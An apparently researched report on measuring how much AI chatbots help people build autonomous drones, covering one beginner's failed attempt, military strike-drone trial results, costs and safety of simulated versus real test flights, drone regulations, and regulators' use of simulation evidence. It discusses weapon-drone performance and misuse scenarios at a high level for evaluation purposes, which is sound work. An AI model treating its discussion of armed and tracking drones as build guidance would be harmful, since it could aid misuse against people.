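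The attempt also shows that wiring problems can delay a beginner for months. It doesn't show how often this happens, since another beginner might connect everything correctly on the first day. One failed attempt is weak evidence even about the overall success rate, because Smith could have been among the few who failed even if 95% of beginners in his position succeeded.

Estimating uplift would require knowing what Smith could have done without chatbots but with the same time, money, web search and hired experts. Hobbyists were building drones that fly satellite-guided routes before chatbots existed, and free autopilots include this function, so the uplift for the flight he achieved might be small. It might be much larger for the tracking software, which he could hardly have written himself in a day, though he might have found a free program that did the same job. He also might never have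 started without chatbots.

The attempt also doesn't show what newer models would change. The project probably began around September 2025, so the chatbots are likely to have improved while Smith was working, and he doesn't say which versions he used at each stage. The chatbots' safeguards also restricted some of the help, so his progress depended on those restrictions as well as on the models' capabilities.

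Smith expects that, without effective regulation, an attempt like his will almost certainly succeed now or within a few years. This is plausible for the software because models have quickly improved at writing it. But the hardware delayed him longer, and one attempt can't show how fast chatbots are getting better at finding hardware faults such as a misplaced wire. A second group of beginners building the same drone with newer models would provide some evidence.

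The Future of Life Institute, which produced a 2017 film about swarms of killer drones, supported the article, so a reader might suspect that the article exaggerates the danger. This makes Smith's admission that he failed more credible, since a success would have suited the project better.

Even as a single case, Smith's could have been more informative if he had logged the hours he spent on each step, the model version and whether a chatbot, a hired expert or he himself solved each problem. An evaluator could then see which steps needed a human expert and, in a later trial, give the control group the same amount of expert help.

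### Four misses in two countries

The army trials show how far outdoor results can fall short of a maker's claims. They provide no evidence about uplift for beginners, because professional engineers built the drones.

In October 2025, the Berlin company Stark demonstrated its Virtus drone to German and British forces. Virtus is a loitering munition, a weapon that can stay over an area while it searches for a target. According to DroneXL (2025), Stark marketed it as an autonomous strike drone. The Jerusalem Post, summarising reporting by the Financial Times, says that Virtus missed on both attempts in Germany and then both at a British Army exercise in Kenya. Stark's chief executive had said that feedback placed Virtus "among the absolute top performers".

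Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*, which draws on interviews with more than a dozen people, describes 35-degree heat and torrential rain at the Kenyan exercise. Stark brought four drones and launched two. The weather may have contributed to the misses, but it can't fully explain them, because another German company, Helsing, reportedly scored 17 hits at the same exercise. Helsing's drone also hit targets in the German trial. The task was therefore possible, which no one has shown for the hardest settings in Anthropic's simulated vehicle test.

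Four misses leave a lot of uncertainty about the drone's true hit rate. If the attempts were independent, the calculation used earlier for Astu and colleagues' three successful flights puts the upper limit on that rate at about 53%. The trials are therefore compatible with a drone that hits half the time, but not with one that hits 90% of the time, which would miss four times in a row only once in 10,000 sets of four attempts.

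The four attempts may not have been independent, though. If one fault caused both misses in Germany and another caused both in Kenya, the evidence would be closer to two attempts than four, and the upper limit on the hit rate would rise from 53% to 78%, still below 90%. A few field failures can therefore refute a claim of near-perfect reliability, although they are far too few to show the real hit rate.

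Stark did not deny the failures. "We did not crash once or twice, we have crashed a hundred times," the company replied, saying this was how it tests and develops its drones. A spokesperson told Militarnyi, a Ukrainian military news site, that the trials were experimental and that Stark had successfully flown more than a dozen missions in Kenya (*Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*). Both counts could be right, because Stark may count a flight that takes off, searches and returns as a successful mission, while the Financial Times counted only attempts to hit a target.

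The results also went out of date quickly. DroneXL (2026) reports that in December 2025, after further evaluations in Germany, the head of the German armed forces cited hit rates above 90%. Stark may have fixed the drone, or the later test may have been easier. The number of launches also matters, because hitting the target in every one of a handful of launches would not establish a rate above 90%.

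Two attack drones, Virtus and Helsing's HX-2, passed live-fire trials in November 2026. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that the German procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rates. Outsiders therefore can't tell what standard the drones met. The trials covered only the last part of a mission, from the approach to the target onwards, and neither drone had completed qualification.

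### Seventeen hits in 17 launches, then five in 14

The HX-2 had done much better than Virtus in the 2025 trials. Helsing claims hit rates "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in Germany, the UK and Kenya. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, reports 17 hits in 17 launches, but at a German training area, not in Kenya. If the count is right, the same kind of calculation gives a true hit rate of at least 84% in those conditions.

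The drone performed much worse at the front in Ukraine. ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026) reproduces a POLITICO report citing internal German defence ministry information that the HX-2 reached its target in 5 of 14 deployments, or 36%. Helsing replied that it had sent only a "low double-digit" number of these drones to the front, too few for reliable conclusions, and that lower hit rates in combat are not unusual.

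The trials did not predict how the drone would perform at the front. If the hit rate had been the same in the trials and in Ukraine, the chance of all nine misses falling among the 14 Ukrainian deployments would have been about 1 in 10,000. Helsing is right that 14 deployments can't give a precise rate, but the 95% interval, about 16% to 61%, is still far below 100%.

It is less clear why they failed to predict it. POLITICO reports mostly technical faults, including unstable video and trouble locking on to targets. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* blames Russian jamming, as did three of the people Bloomberg interviewed, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026). These explanations may overlap, because an operator whose video breaks up might not know whether the cause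 is a weak transmitter or a Russian jammer, and could record it as either.

A Ukrainian regiment may have tested the drone without its AI on board. According to a German defence ministry presentation reported by Bloomberg and summarised by Espreso, components meant to help the drone navigate without a pilot were missing. Helsing rejected many of Bloomberg's findings, and the ministry said its management had not reviewed or approved the presentation, Kyiv Post reports. If the presentation was right, the tests provide little evidence of how well the missing software would have worked.

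Figures from small trials also change meaning as news outlets repeat them. The Slovene article *Blamaža sodobnih nemških dronov* (2026) ("The embarrassment of modern German drones") first calls the HX-2 only 25% accurate. It later explains that 25% of the drones could be launched in one set of tests, because of mechanical problems with the catapult, and that 5 of 14 reached the target. The two figures can't describe the same 14 drones, since five is more than 25% of 14. Neither measures the accuracy of the drone's software, because the 25% depends on the catapult and the 5 of 14 depends on the whole mission.

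Other front-line reports were more favourable. Helsing says the unit that tested the HX-2 asked for more than 1,000 additional drones. The request doesn't measure the drone's success rate, and an army may well want a drone that misses more often than it hits if the alternatives are worse or cost more.

### Test ranges and the front line

A staged outdoor test uses real weather and sensors, but the organisers still control many of the conditions. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a flight over a snowy Swedish test range in January 2026. The drone found several objects, ranked an armoured vehicle as the most valuable and struck it. People had set the mission's limits beforehand, a pilot stood by to take over, and the drone kept a continuous radio link. The flight shows that a drone can find, rank and strike a target outdoors, but not how often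 it would succeed or what it would do if the link failed.

Trial results also depend on who flies the drone. Two people told the Financial Times that Stark would not let soldiers fly its drones in the trials. Soldiers flew the HX-2 for 18 days in Kenya without direct support from its developer, Helsing, according to Defence Blog's *British Army trials new recon-strike drones in Kenya*, though that account comes from a Helsing employee. When the maker's staff fly the drone, the trial tests their expertise along with the drone. An uplift study would have the same problem if the researchers flew the participants' drones for them and quietly corrected mistakes.

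In operational use, an opponent tries to make the drone fail and, unlike wind, can learn from each attack and change its jamming or hide its vehicles better. The maker can then change the drone. Resilience Media reports that the American company Anduril had early trouble with electronic warfare in Ukraine and later did better with a new drone. A success rate from the front therefore applies to one version of the drone against one set of defences, and may be wrong a few months later.

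Operational results are also harder to check. A test range has cameras and observers, but drones that fly with little or no radio link may leave few operator logs or video recordings (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Outsiders may hear about a spectacular hit or a crash in a city but never learn how many other drones flew, which they would need to know to calculate a success rate.

Drones can kill people even on flights that a trial would record as misses, so a low success rate at the front doesn't mean that they do little harm. Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, relays a New York Times report that an experimental Russian drone flying entirely under AI control in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 hit a wall before reaching its target and exploded, killing three civilians.

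Evaluators could add some opposition to a find-and-follow trial without running it in a war zone. Where flight rules allow, they could ask the person being followed to try to lose the drone, then show them recordings of earlier flights and let them try again. This would test the software against someone who adapts, and every attempt would be recorded.

Front-line results may also understate how well drones would work for civilian misuse. Someone using a drone to unlawfully follow a person through a quiet suburb would probably face no jamming, and the person might not notice the drone. A staged flight in ordinary weather could be closer to those conditions than anything from Ukraine.

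## Cost, safety and law at each tier

A staged outdoor flight needs a field, several staff and a legal basis for flying there, while a simulated flight needs little more than a computer. As a harmless example, suppose a team wants to know how often an existing program can get a 1 kg drone to find a cart with an orange marker and follow it for two minutes.

### Pricing one test four times

The prices, times and crash rates in the table are rough estimates for a small team whose staff cost $80 an hour. Each tier reuses the equipment from the tiers to its left.

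| | SITL | Bench HIL | Netted indoor flight | Outdoor flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment, bought once | $3,000 (workstation) | $1,000 (boards, power supply) | $5,500 (net, three drones, spares) | $1,500 (field equipment, more spares) |
| Staff time to set up | 40 hours | 40 hours | 24 hours | 40 hours |
| Runs per day | 1,920 | 120 | 30 | 20 |
| Staff hours per day | 1 | 4 | 16 | 30 |
| Expected breakages per day | None | $5 | 3 crashes, $90 | 2 crashes, $300 |
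| Cost per day | $82 | $325 | $1,670 | $4,030 |
| Cost per run | $0.04 | $2.70 | $56 | $200 |

The simulated figure is based on four copies of the simulator running day and night, at three minutes per flight. The bench rig runs in real time for eight hours and needs a minute to reset between flights. Indoors, two people change batteries, reposition the cart and repair the drone, so each three-minute flight takes about 12 minutes in total. Hiring a room adds $300. Motion-capture cameras could add tens of thousands of dollars, but this test doesn't need them because the drone uses its own camera.

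An outdoor day takes three people ten hours each, including travel, plus $400 for the site and vehicle. If bad weather ruins one planned day in four after the staff have already set out, each successful day also has to cover a third of the cost of a wasted one, which adds about $930.

Simulation is the cheapest tier. Using AeroEval, a system that checks AI-written drone missions in simulation, Astu and colleagues paid about $0.03 in model fees for each program that o3-mini wrote and checked, and $0.07 to $0.14 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their search-and-follow mission, which closely resembles the cart test, needed 19 programs for ten successful runs. At about $0.03 per program, each success cost about $0.06.

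The time per success varied much more. A successful run, including any rewritten programs, took about two minutes for search and follow but up to 2.4 hours for the radio-tower inspection. A workstation running one simulation at a time could complete about 750 search-and-follow runs in a day, or ten radio-tower inspections.

These fees are for a small model that wrote short programs from a detailed briefing. A leading model that spends an hour writing, testing and correcting its own software might cost an estimated $10 per program. If every simulated flight tests a new program, that fee is about 250 times the cost of the flight. A team can save money by flying each program many times before paying for another.

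Simulation is cheap per run but expensive to set up. The workstation and a week spent building the field, the cart and the scoring software cost about $6,200. Spread over only 20 simulated flights, that is $310 per flight, more than an outdoor flight costs once a team has its drone and site ready.

### Propellers, nets and manual overrides

Testing in simulation can't hurt anyone as long as the program isn't connected to a real drone. Autopilots accept much the same commands in simulation and in flight, so a program with the wrong network address could start the motors of a real drone nearby. Keeping real drones switched off, or on a separate network, prevents this. Running AI-written code in an isolated environment stops it from accidentally deleting files or contacting other machines.

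The standard precaution in bench tests is to remove the propellers. PX4's hardware-in-the-loop mode blocks the motors, but someone might forget to switch it on, and a motor that starts unexpectedly does little damage without a propeller. Lithium batteries can catch fire if damaged or overcharged, so a current-limited power supply is safer for a bench test that lasts all day.

Indoor flight exposes staff to spinning propellers and falling drones. A net separates the drone from the staff, who wear eye protection and stay outside until the motors have stopped. A tether can also stop the drone from flying away, but it may tangle in the propellers, and its weight and pull change how the drone flies. Propeller guards also change how the drone flies because they add weight and catch the air.

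A person also needs a manual override, normally a switch on a separate radio controller that takes control from the AI-written program. The override should work through the autopilot, since a frozen program can't be relied on to hand over control. Staff should test the override before each session.

Cutting the motors is another way to override a drone, but how hard it hits the ground depends on its height. A 1 kg drone that falls 3 metres inside a net lands at about 7.7 metres per second, with 29 joules of energy. If it falls 30 metres outdoors, it lands with ten times as much energy, ignoring air resistance. Cutting the motors is therefore a sensible first response in a low net, but outdoors it is usually better to make the drone hover or land.

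Outdoors, a safety pilot watches the drone with the controller in hand, while an observer looks out for people and other aircraft. The pilot needs room to react. At 5 metres per second, a drone covers 5 metres during a one-second reaction. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 3 more metres to stop (5² / (2 × 4)). A bystander 6 metres ahead would be too close even with an alert pilot. The near-collision in Project Fetch showed that mistakes in such simple calculations happen.

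A geofence is a boundary stored in the autopilot, which makes the drone stop, turn back or land when the drone reaches it. The autopilot reacts faster than a person, but the geofence is only as accurate as the drone's position estimate. With a satellite positioning error of 4 metres and a stopping distance of 3 metres, the boundary should be at least 7 metres inside the edge of the safe area. The AI-written program should not have permission to change the geofence.

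Safety precautions can also affect the results. Suppose the program succeeds in 14 of 20 flights and fails in three, and the safety pilot takes over in the other three. Leaving out the interrupted flights gives a success rate of 82%, and counting them as failures gives 70%. If all three would have succeeded without the takeover, the rate would have been 85%. A team should decide how to count interrupted flights before the first flight, and report the number of takeovers. Otherwise a nervous pilot could make good software look bad, or a team could leave out its worst flights without telling readers.

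### What changes when the drone leaves the building

Simulated flights are not subject to airspace law, but export controls can still apply. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, these controls can cover software and technical data as well as equipment. Sending a controlled file to a colleague abroad can count as an export, and in the United States, so can showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the same office. Cart-following software built on published algorithms is unlikely to need a licence, but code written for military drones may well need one, even if it has only run in a simulator. A team should check before it shares code or flight data across borders. The same duty applies at every other tier, so export law is rarely a reason to choose simulation over a bench rig.

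Aviation law applies once a drone flies in open air. The table summarises the main rules for the 1 kg drone, assuming the team built it and isn't flying it for recreation. Regulators amend these rules often, so a team should read the current text before flying.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor flight | Outside the flight rules | Outside the flight rules | Outside the flight rules, as is a fully closed net outdoors |
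| Outdoor flight within sight | Certified pilot and registered drone, normally up to 400 feet | No prior authorisation up to 120 metres, but registration and an online test | Similar limits, with registration and an online test |
| Flight beyond sight | Waiver from the aviation regulator | Normally an authorisation based on a risk assessment | Normally an authorisation based on a risk assessment |
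| Flight over people | Participants, people under adequate cover, or others if the drone meets special safety standards | No uninvolved people in the flight area | At least 50 metres from uninvolved people |
| Dropped objects | Illegal if they create an undue hazard | Illegal without authorisation | Illegal without authorisation |
| Armed drones | Illegal without federal authorisation | Mainly a matter for national weapons law | Firearms and explosives law applies |

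The American rules come mostly from Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, but the ban on attaching a dangerous weapon comes from a 2018 statute, with a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. The European rules come from Implementing Regulation 2019/947. The EU and UK columns are similar because the United Kingdom kept that regulation when it left the EU, though it has since amended it.

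Netted indoor flight therefore avoids most of this law, although workplace safety law still applies. The United Kingdom treats a closed net as indoors, which is useful because a net in a field lets in real wind and sunlight. A test there could cover much of what an outdoor flight adds, and it wouldn't need a flight authorisation as long as the drone can't escape. Elsewhere, a team should ask the regulator whether its net counts as indoors.

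The cart test can be legal in all three places without special permission if the drone stays low, within sight and away from the public. In the EU and the United Kingdom, a home-built drone of this weight must also stay at least 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas. With a remote-controlled cart, nobody would need to walk near the drone.

The European regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the pilot can't intervene. With a working manual override, the cart test doesn't meet that definition, even if the software does all the flying. American rules likewise require the pilot to be able to direct the drone. The safety pilot is therefore a legal requirement as well as a precaution.

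The European regulation also relaxes the line-of-sight rule for drones in "follow-me mode", but only when the drone follows its own pilot within a set radius. The exception wouldn't cover a test in which the drone follows a cart pushed by somebody else.

These rules limit what a team can test in real flight. Anthropic's simulated tests included releasing a payload, and flying that test outdoors in the EU would require an authorisation even if the payload were a small sandbag. Testing whether a drone picks the right person out of a crowd would be harder still, because small drones generally may not fly over crowds without special permission. Legal outdoor tests are therefore likely to be easier than the situations that worry evaluators, so high success rates in them may not carry over to those situations.

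### Flight beyond line of sight in the United States

A cart that stays in one field is easy to keep in sight. If it travels 2 kilometres along a farm track, the pilot will lose sight of the drone unless someone walks or drives behind the cart. American teams need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly a drone out of the pilot's sight. The FAA has been working on a general rule, Part 108, to replace these case-by-case waivers.

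The FAA's Part 108 rule was still not final at the start of December 2026. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025 and had a statutory deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final version. A White House office had been reviewing the rule since 10 July.

The FAA had missed earlier dates, including a presidential deadline of 1 February 2026. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* attributes the delay to a long government shutdown and a second round of questions about location-tracking and detection technology. A senior transport official told the industry that the final rule would closely resemble the published proposal.

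The FAA's proposed drone rule would make flights beyond line of sight routine for operators who meet standard requirements (Ray, 2026, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*). These include certifying the operator, identifying the drone by radio and detecting other aircraft in time to avoid them. The drone would often have right of way over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

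This would help a delivery company that repeats the same flight a thousand times a week more than it would help an evaluator who makes 20 flights in total. An evaluator's home-built drone would need to detect other aircraft, which is unrelated to following a cart and could cost more than the rest of the test. For a small study, it will probably remain cheaper to keep the drone in sight, or to simulate the long route and fly only its hardest 200 metres.

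### Restrictions on foreign-made drones

American teams may also have trouble buying the drone they want. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them. In December 2025, it added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List, so new models cannot get this authorisation.

Teams can still fly the drones they own. The FCC (2026) explains in its January fact sheet that the restriction affects only new models, and that companies can still import and sell models that already have authorisation. The restriction also covers critical components, including flight controllers, motors and drone cameras, so it can affect a bench rig as well as a flight. However, a general-purpose camera isn't covered just because it could be attached to a drone, and parts that never needed authorisation still don't need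 it.

Steptoe's *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List* describes exemptions, now running until 1 January 2028, for drones on a list cleared by the Pentagon and for American-made drones with more than 65% domestic content by cost. Foreign manufacturers can also seek individual approval if they commit to moving production to the United States.

An exemption for toys is of little use for this test because it excludes drones with cameras, and a drone could hardly look for a cart without one. A toy drone must also weigh under 150 grams and have no satellite positioning or brushless motors. The Tello that Astu and colleagues flew weighs about 80 grams, but a new model like it would not qualify because of its camera.

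The restrictions may grow. On 17 July 2026, the FCC proposed banning imports and marketing of already authorised drones and components from nine companies, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). Four days later, a second proposal covered foreign drones that the government regards as having military capabilities, including those with thermal cameras or lidar. That ban would not apply to sales for "commercial testing and product development", according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). This exclusion would probably cover a company that tests its own flight software, but it is less clear whether it would cover a university studying AI uplift.

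The FCC's restrictions were still changing in November. *FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans* (Dreid, 2026) reports further exemptions, and *Pentagon Opposes DJI, Autel Bid To Revisit FCC Ban* (Cole, 2026) reports that the Pentagon opposed requests from the Chinese manufacturers DJI and Autel to reconsider their inclusion in the ban.

For an evaluator, the main risk is that a drone becomes unavailable halfway through a series of tests. If a team flies this year's AI models on one aircraft and next year's on another, it can't tell how much of any improvement came from the models. Buying enough spares at the start avoids this problem. Switching to exempt drones may be expensive, though. If each cost $4,000 instead of $500, three would add $10,500 to the budget, more than the price of two outdoor days.

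An FCC waiver allows existing foreign drones to receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029. An update may fix a security fault but can also change how the drone flies, so a team should record the software version and avoid updating between testing the groups it wants to compare.

### One outdoor day or 90,000 simulated runs

At the estimated prices, an outdoor day of 20 flights costs as much as about 94,000 simulated flights of an existing program, which would take the workstation seven weeks to run. If each simulated flight needed a new program at $10, the same money would buy only about 400.

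Simulation is much better value for finding rare faults, provided the simulator can reproduce them. Suppose a program turns the wrong way in 1% of flights when the cart passes behind a tree. A team needs 299 flights for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Those 299 flights cost about $13 in simulation and $60,000 outdoors. Jiang and colleagues also point out that a team can safely repeat dangerous situations in simulation, such as collisions or the loss of satellite positioning.

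But if the program loses track of the cart only when low sun shines into the camera, 94,000 flights in a simulator that doesn't model glare won't reveal the fault. An afternoon of outdoor testing might reveal it on the first flight.

To estimate how often the drone succeeds, a team has to compare the simulator's bias with the random error in a small number of real flights. If the true success rate is 50%, the standard error from 20 independent outdoor flights is

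√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 11 percentage points.

With 94,000 simulated flights, the random error is only about 0.2 points, but adding more flights does not reduce the simulator's bias. The 20 real flights give a better estimate than the simulation if the simulator overstates success by 20 points, but a worse one if it overstates success by 5 points. In the second case, the team would need 100 outdoor flights to match the simulation, which would cost about $20,000.

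Flights on the same day share the same light, wind and field, so two half-days in different weather would usually be more informative than one full day. They also involve more travel.

A team can't know the simulator's bias until it has made some real flights, so it makes sense to pay for a few early, even if most of the budget goes to simulation. Choosing those flights at random from the simulated situations also lets the team correct the rest of its simulated results. Jiang and colleagues note that teams can also replay the sensor data recorded on real flights to check later versions of the software. Replay works best for parts such as detecting the cart. It can't fully test how well the drone follows the cart, because the recorded images don't change when the new software would have steered differently.

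Netted indoor flight is often a good compromise. For the price of one outdoor day, a team gets about 72 indoor flights with a real camera and real motors. Outdoor flight is worth the extra money if the claim is about wind, sunlight, satellite positioning or distances too long for a hall. If the claim is only that the software recognises and follows a real cart, most of the extra money goes on travel and weather delays.

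The choice of tier also affects how to design an uplift study. In the earlier example, where success rises from 30% without AI to 60% with it, a trial needed 84 builders with one flight each or 64 with two. If each builder costs $300 to recruit and pay (another estimate), the totals are as follows:

| | 84 builders, one flight each | 64 builders, two flights each |
|---|---|---|
| Netted indoor flight | $29,900 | $26,400 |
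| Outdoor flight | $42,000 | $44,800 |

The second flight saves money indoors but not outdoors. With it, the team needs 20 fewer builders, which saves $6,000, but 44 more flights, so it reduces the total cost only if a flight costs less than about $136. Paying people more would favour repeated flights, because using fewer builders would save more.

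## How vehicle and aviation regulators accept simulation as evidence

An evaluator who can pay for 94,000 simulated flights or 20 outdoor ones has to decide how far to trust the simulator. Regulators of driverless cars face the same decision, and a United Nations method describes how car makers should check a simulator before relying on it. A European method for approving drone flights requires more proof from operators as the danger to bystanders grows. Regulators designed both methods to protect people from faulty machines, so an evaluator would have to adapt them to measure uplift.

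### Thirty million hours without a death

Car regulators accept simulation partly because road tests alone would take too long. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) discusses an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing with 95% confidence that a car meets this limit would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death (3 / 10⁻⁷). A thousand cars driving day and night would need more than three years to complete those hours, and a major software change could require restarting the test.

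The UN method therefore combines several kinds of evidence. DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), a French government guide, lists audits, simulation, track tests and tests in real conditions. An audit examines how the company finds and handles risks. Simulation covers many situations, including dangerous ones, and track tests repeat some of them with a real car. Road tests add unscripted traffic. The UN's 2026 rules also require monitoring after the cars go into service, which can reveal problems the earlier tests missed.

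UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The rules come in two versions because countries approve cars differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of car before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

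Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

A co-chair of the drafting group said that the new rules rely more on the company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough.

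### Checking the simulator step by step

The EU already uses this method. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes a credibility assessment, which determines what a manufacturer may use its simulator to show. In outline, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer states what it will test in the simulator, what the simulator leaves out and how closely the results must match reality for that purpose.

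2. The manufacturer and the assessor consider what would happen if the simulator were wrong. A simulator needs the full assessment if errors could injure people and the approval depends heavily on its results. Less critical tools may need only part of it, or none.

3. The manufacturer documents the training of the people who check and use the simulator. It also keeps every version used for the approval and records which version and settings produced each result.

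4. Engineers verify that the simulator calculates correctly. They look for programming faults and rounding errors, then change the inputs slightly to find out which ones affect the results most.

5. They validate the simulator by comparing it with physical measurements, such as how often a sensor detects a pedestrian, how the car's speed changes, or when it starts to brake.

6. They estimate the remaining uncertainty and add a safety margin. Suppose a simulated car stops 1.2 metres from a pedestrian. If the simulated stopping distance could be wrong by 0.8 metres, the car still passes. If it could be wrong by 1.5 metres, the simulation doesn't show that the car would stop in time.

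7. The manufacturer collects all this in a "simulation handbook". The authority reviews the evidence and may run physical tests of its own.

Verification checks whether a simulator solves its equations correctly, so it would not catch a wrong value for the drone's mass. In Arza and colleagues' simulation, for example, the real drone was 20% heavier than the simulated one. Validation, which compares the simulation with real flights, would reveal the difference.

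The regulation sets no general figure for how closely simulation must match reality. The manufacturer chooses the measures and the tolerance, and must justify them. This flexibility is sensible because an error of 20 centimetres matters more when parking than on an empty motorway, but it also lets a manufacturer propose a tolerance that its simulator can easily meet. The regulation does require the manufacturer to set the tolerance before the comparison, which makes it harder to adjust the standard to fit the result.

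The regulation lets manufacturers validate "one or more" of the sensor models, the vehicle model and the whole simulator. Validating only the parts could miss errors that accumulate across them, just as five good scores on Drone-Bench's sub-tasks do not guarantee a successful flight. Physical tests of the complete car reduce this risk.

### The tests an authority has to see

Under the EU regulation, approval can't rest on simulation alone. The authority must carry out or watch a minimum set of physical tests, except any that don't apply to the car's intended use. For example, the car has to keep its lane for at least five minutes, avoid a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 kilometres per hour and stop safely behind a vehicle that brakes hard. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and road curvature, so the manufacturer can't pick only the easiest ones.

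After approval, the manufacturer must report serious accidents without delay and submit a yearly report showing that the car's record on the road is consistent with the safety assessment made before sale. If the simulator was too optimistic, that may show up in these reports, but only after people have been exposed to the risk.

The EU amended the regulation in March 2026 but left these credibility principles unchanged. The amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, adds tests for cars that park themselves and begins to lift the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle.

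Regulators are still revising the UN method. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the European Commission has listed simulation credibility and testing among the topics for the next phase, and Japan has proposed studying systems in which one AI model does the entire driving task. Investigators may struggle to reproduce such a model's mistakes or find their causes. AI-written flight software may be easier to examine, because an engineer can read the program and rerun it on the same sensor data.

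### From a declaration to an EASA certificate

European drone operators need an authorisation for many riskier flights, such as following the cart out of the pilot's sight for 2 kilometres along a farm track. They can apply using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The current edition, SORA 2.5, is in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), published by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

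The operator first assesses the danger to people on the ground, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and then the danger to other aircraft. Together, these determine the flight's specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), which ranges from I to VI. The SAIL determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives on matters such as the drone's design, crew training and bad weather.

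For each objective, SORA rates a measure's integrity (how well it reduces the risk) and its assurance (how certain we can be that it does). The overall rating is the lower of the two, so an excellent parachute supported only by a declaration gets a low rating.

| Assurance | What the applicant provides | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A declaration that the measure is good enough | The authority may ask for evidence |
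| Medium | A declaration and supporting evidence | The authority receives the evidence, unless the applicant used a method published by EASA |
| High | Evidence that the measure is good enough | The authority, or a body it has designated, verifies the measure |

Higher SAILs also require stronger proof of the drone's design. At levels I to III, the authority may accept a statement from the designer. Level IV requires a design verification report from EASA, and levels V and VI require an EASA type certificate, the kind of approval that crewed aircraft have. sUAS News' *Means of compliance (MoC) for the design of UAS* (2024) describes work on standard methods and declaration forms for level III, which should make designers' statements easier to compare.

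More dangerous flights need more proof because the drone must lose control less often. SORA aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Suppose, with invented figures, that one loss of control in 10,000 kills somebody over farmland, and one in 100 over a town. To meet the target, the drone could lose control once every 100 hours over farmland, but only once every 10,000 hours over the town. Demonstrating these rates with 95% confidence would take about 300 flight hours without a loss of control for farmland and 30,000 for the town. A small company might manage 300 hours, but 30,000 would be impractical, so for town flights it would have to rely much more on analysis and outside checks of the design.

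SORA's main text leaves the criteria for each objective to annexes and doesn't specify when simulation can replace a flight test. In SORA 2.0 (2019), an operator at medium assurance could use either flight tests or a simulation shown to be valid for that purpose to prove that its emergency procedures worked. At high assurance, the flight tests also had to cover the drone's full range of flying conditions, or be at least as demanding as tests that did, and an independent party had to validate them.

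### Where a simulated result counts

Both schemes support the rule that a simulated result counts within the conditions for which someone has checked the simulator against reality, and that the required proof grows with the possible harm. The first part is clearest in the EU car regulation, where the credibility assessment defines the "envelope" in which a manufacturer may use the simulator. The second part is clearest in SORA, whose requirements progress from declarations to certificates.

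SORA also limits the use of real flights as evidence. Operators can't automatically use the safety record of drones on low-risk flights to support a riskier operation. Evaluators should likewise treat a successful flight over an empty field as weak evidence about flying over a crowded square.

The envelope has to extend beyond the exact situations tested, or simulation would add nothing. Under the car regulation, manufacturers should choose enough varied test situations to indicate that the simulator will also work in others. For a drone, checks in winds of 2, 4 and 6 metres per second would make a simulated flight in a wind of 5 metres per second fairly credible, but not one in a wind of 12. Even small extensions can be risky. Arza and colleagues' real drone made 20 successful straight passes through a gap, but when it approached at 30 degrees, one of its arms came out of its joint in 1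 of 20 passes.

### Opposite safety margins

A regulator assesses whether a known system is safe, while an uplift evaluator assesses how much an unknown user gains from AI. A simulation that overstates performance can therefore lead a regulator to approve an unsafe system, but can lead an evaluator worried about misuse to overestimate the danger.

| | Safety regulator | Evaluator worried about misuse |
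|---|---|---|
| Most costly error | Approving a system that fails | Missing a dangerous gain from AI |
| Simulated result that most needs a physical check | The system works | AI gives little or no uplift |
| Cautious assumption | Real performance is worse | Real uplift is larger |
| Conditions that matter most | The worst in which the system may operate | The best that a user could choose |

If AI raises the success rate by 20 percentage points in simulation, and the simulator could be wrong by 15 points in either direction, the real uplift could be anywhere from 5 to 35 points. A rescue service deciding whether to pay for AI access should plan on 5 points, much as a regulator would, while an evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous gain has to consider 35.

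An evaluator therefore shouldn't dismiss a worrying result just because it comes from simulation, but should be cautious about relying on a reassuring one. Anthropic's models almost never succeeded in its hardest simulated vehicle settings. A car regulator could reasonably refuse to approve software with those scores, but an evaluator can't conclude from them that models are unable to do the task in reality.

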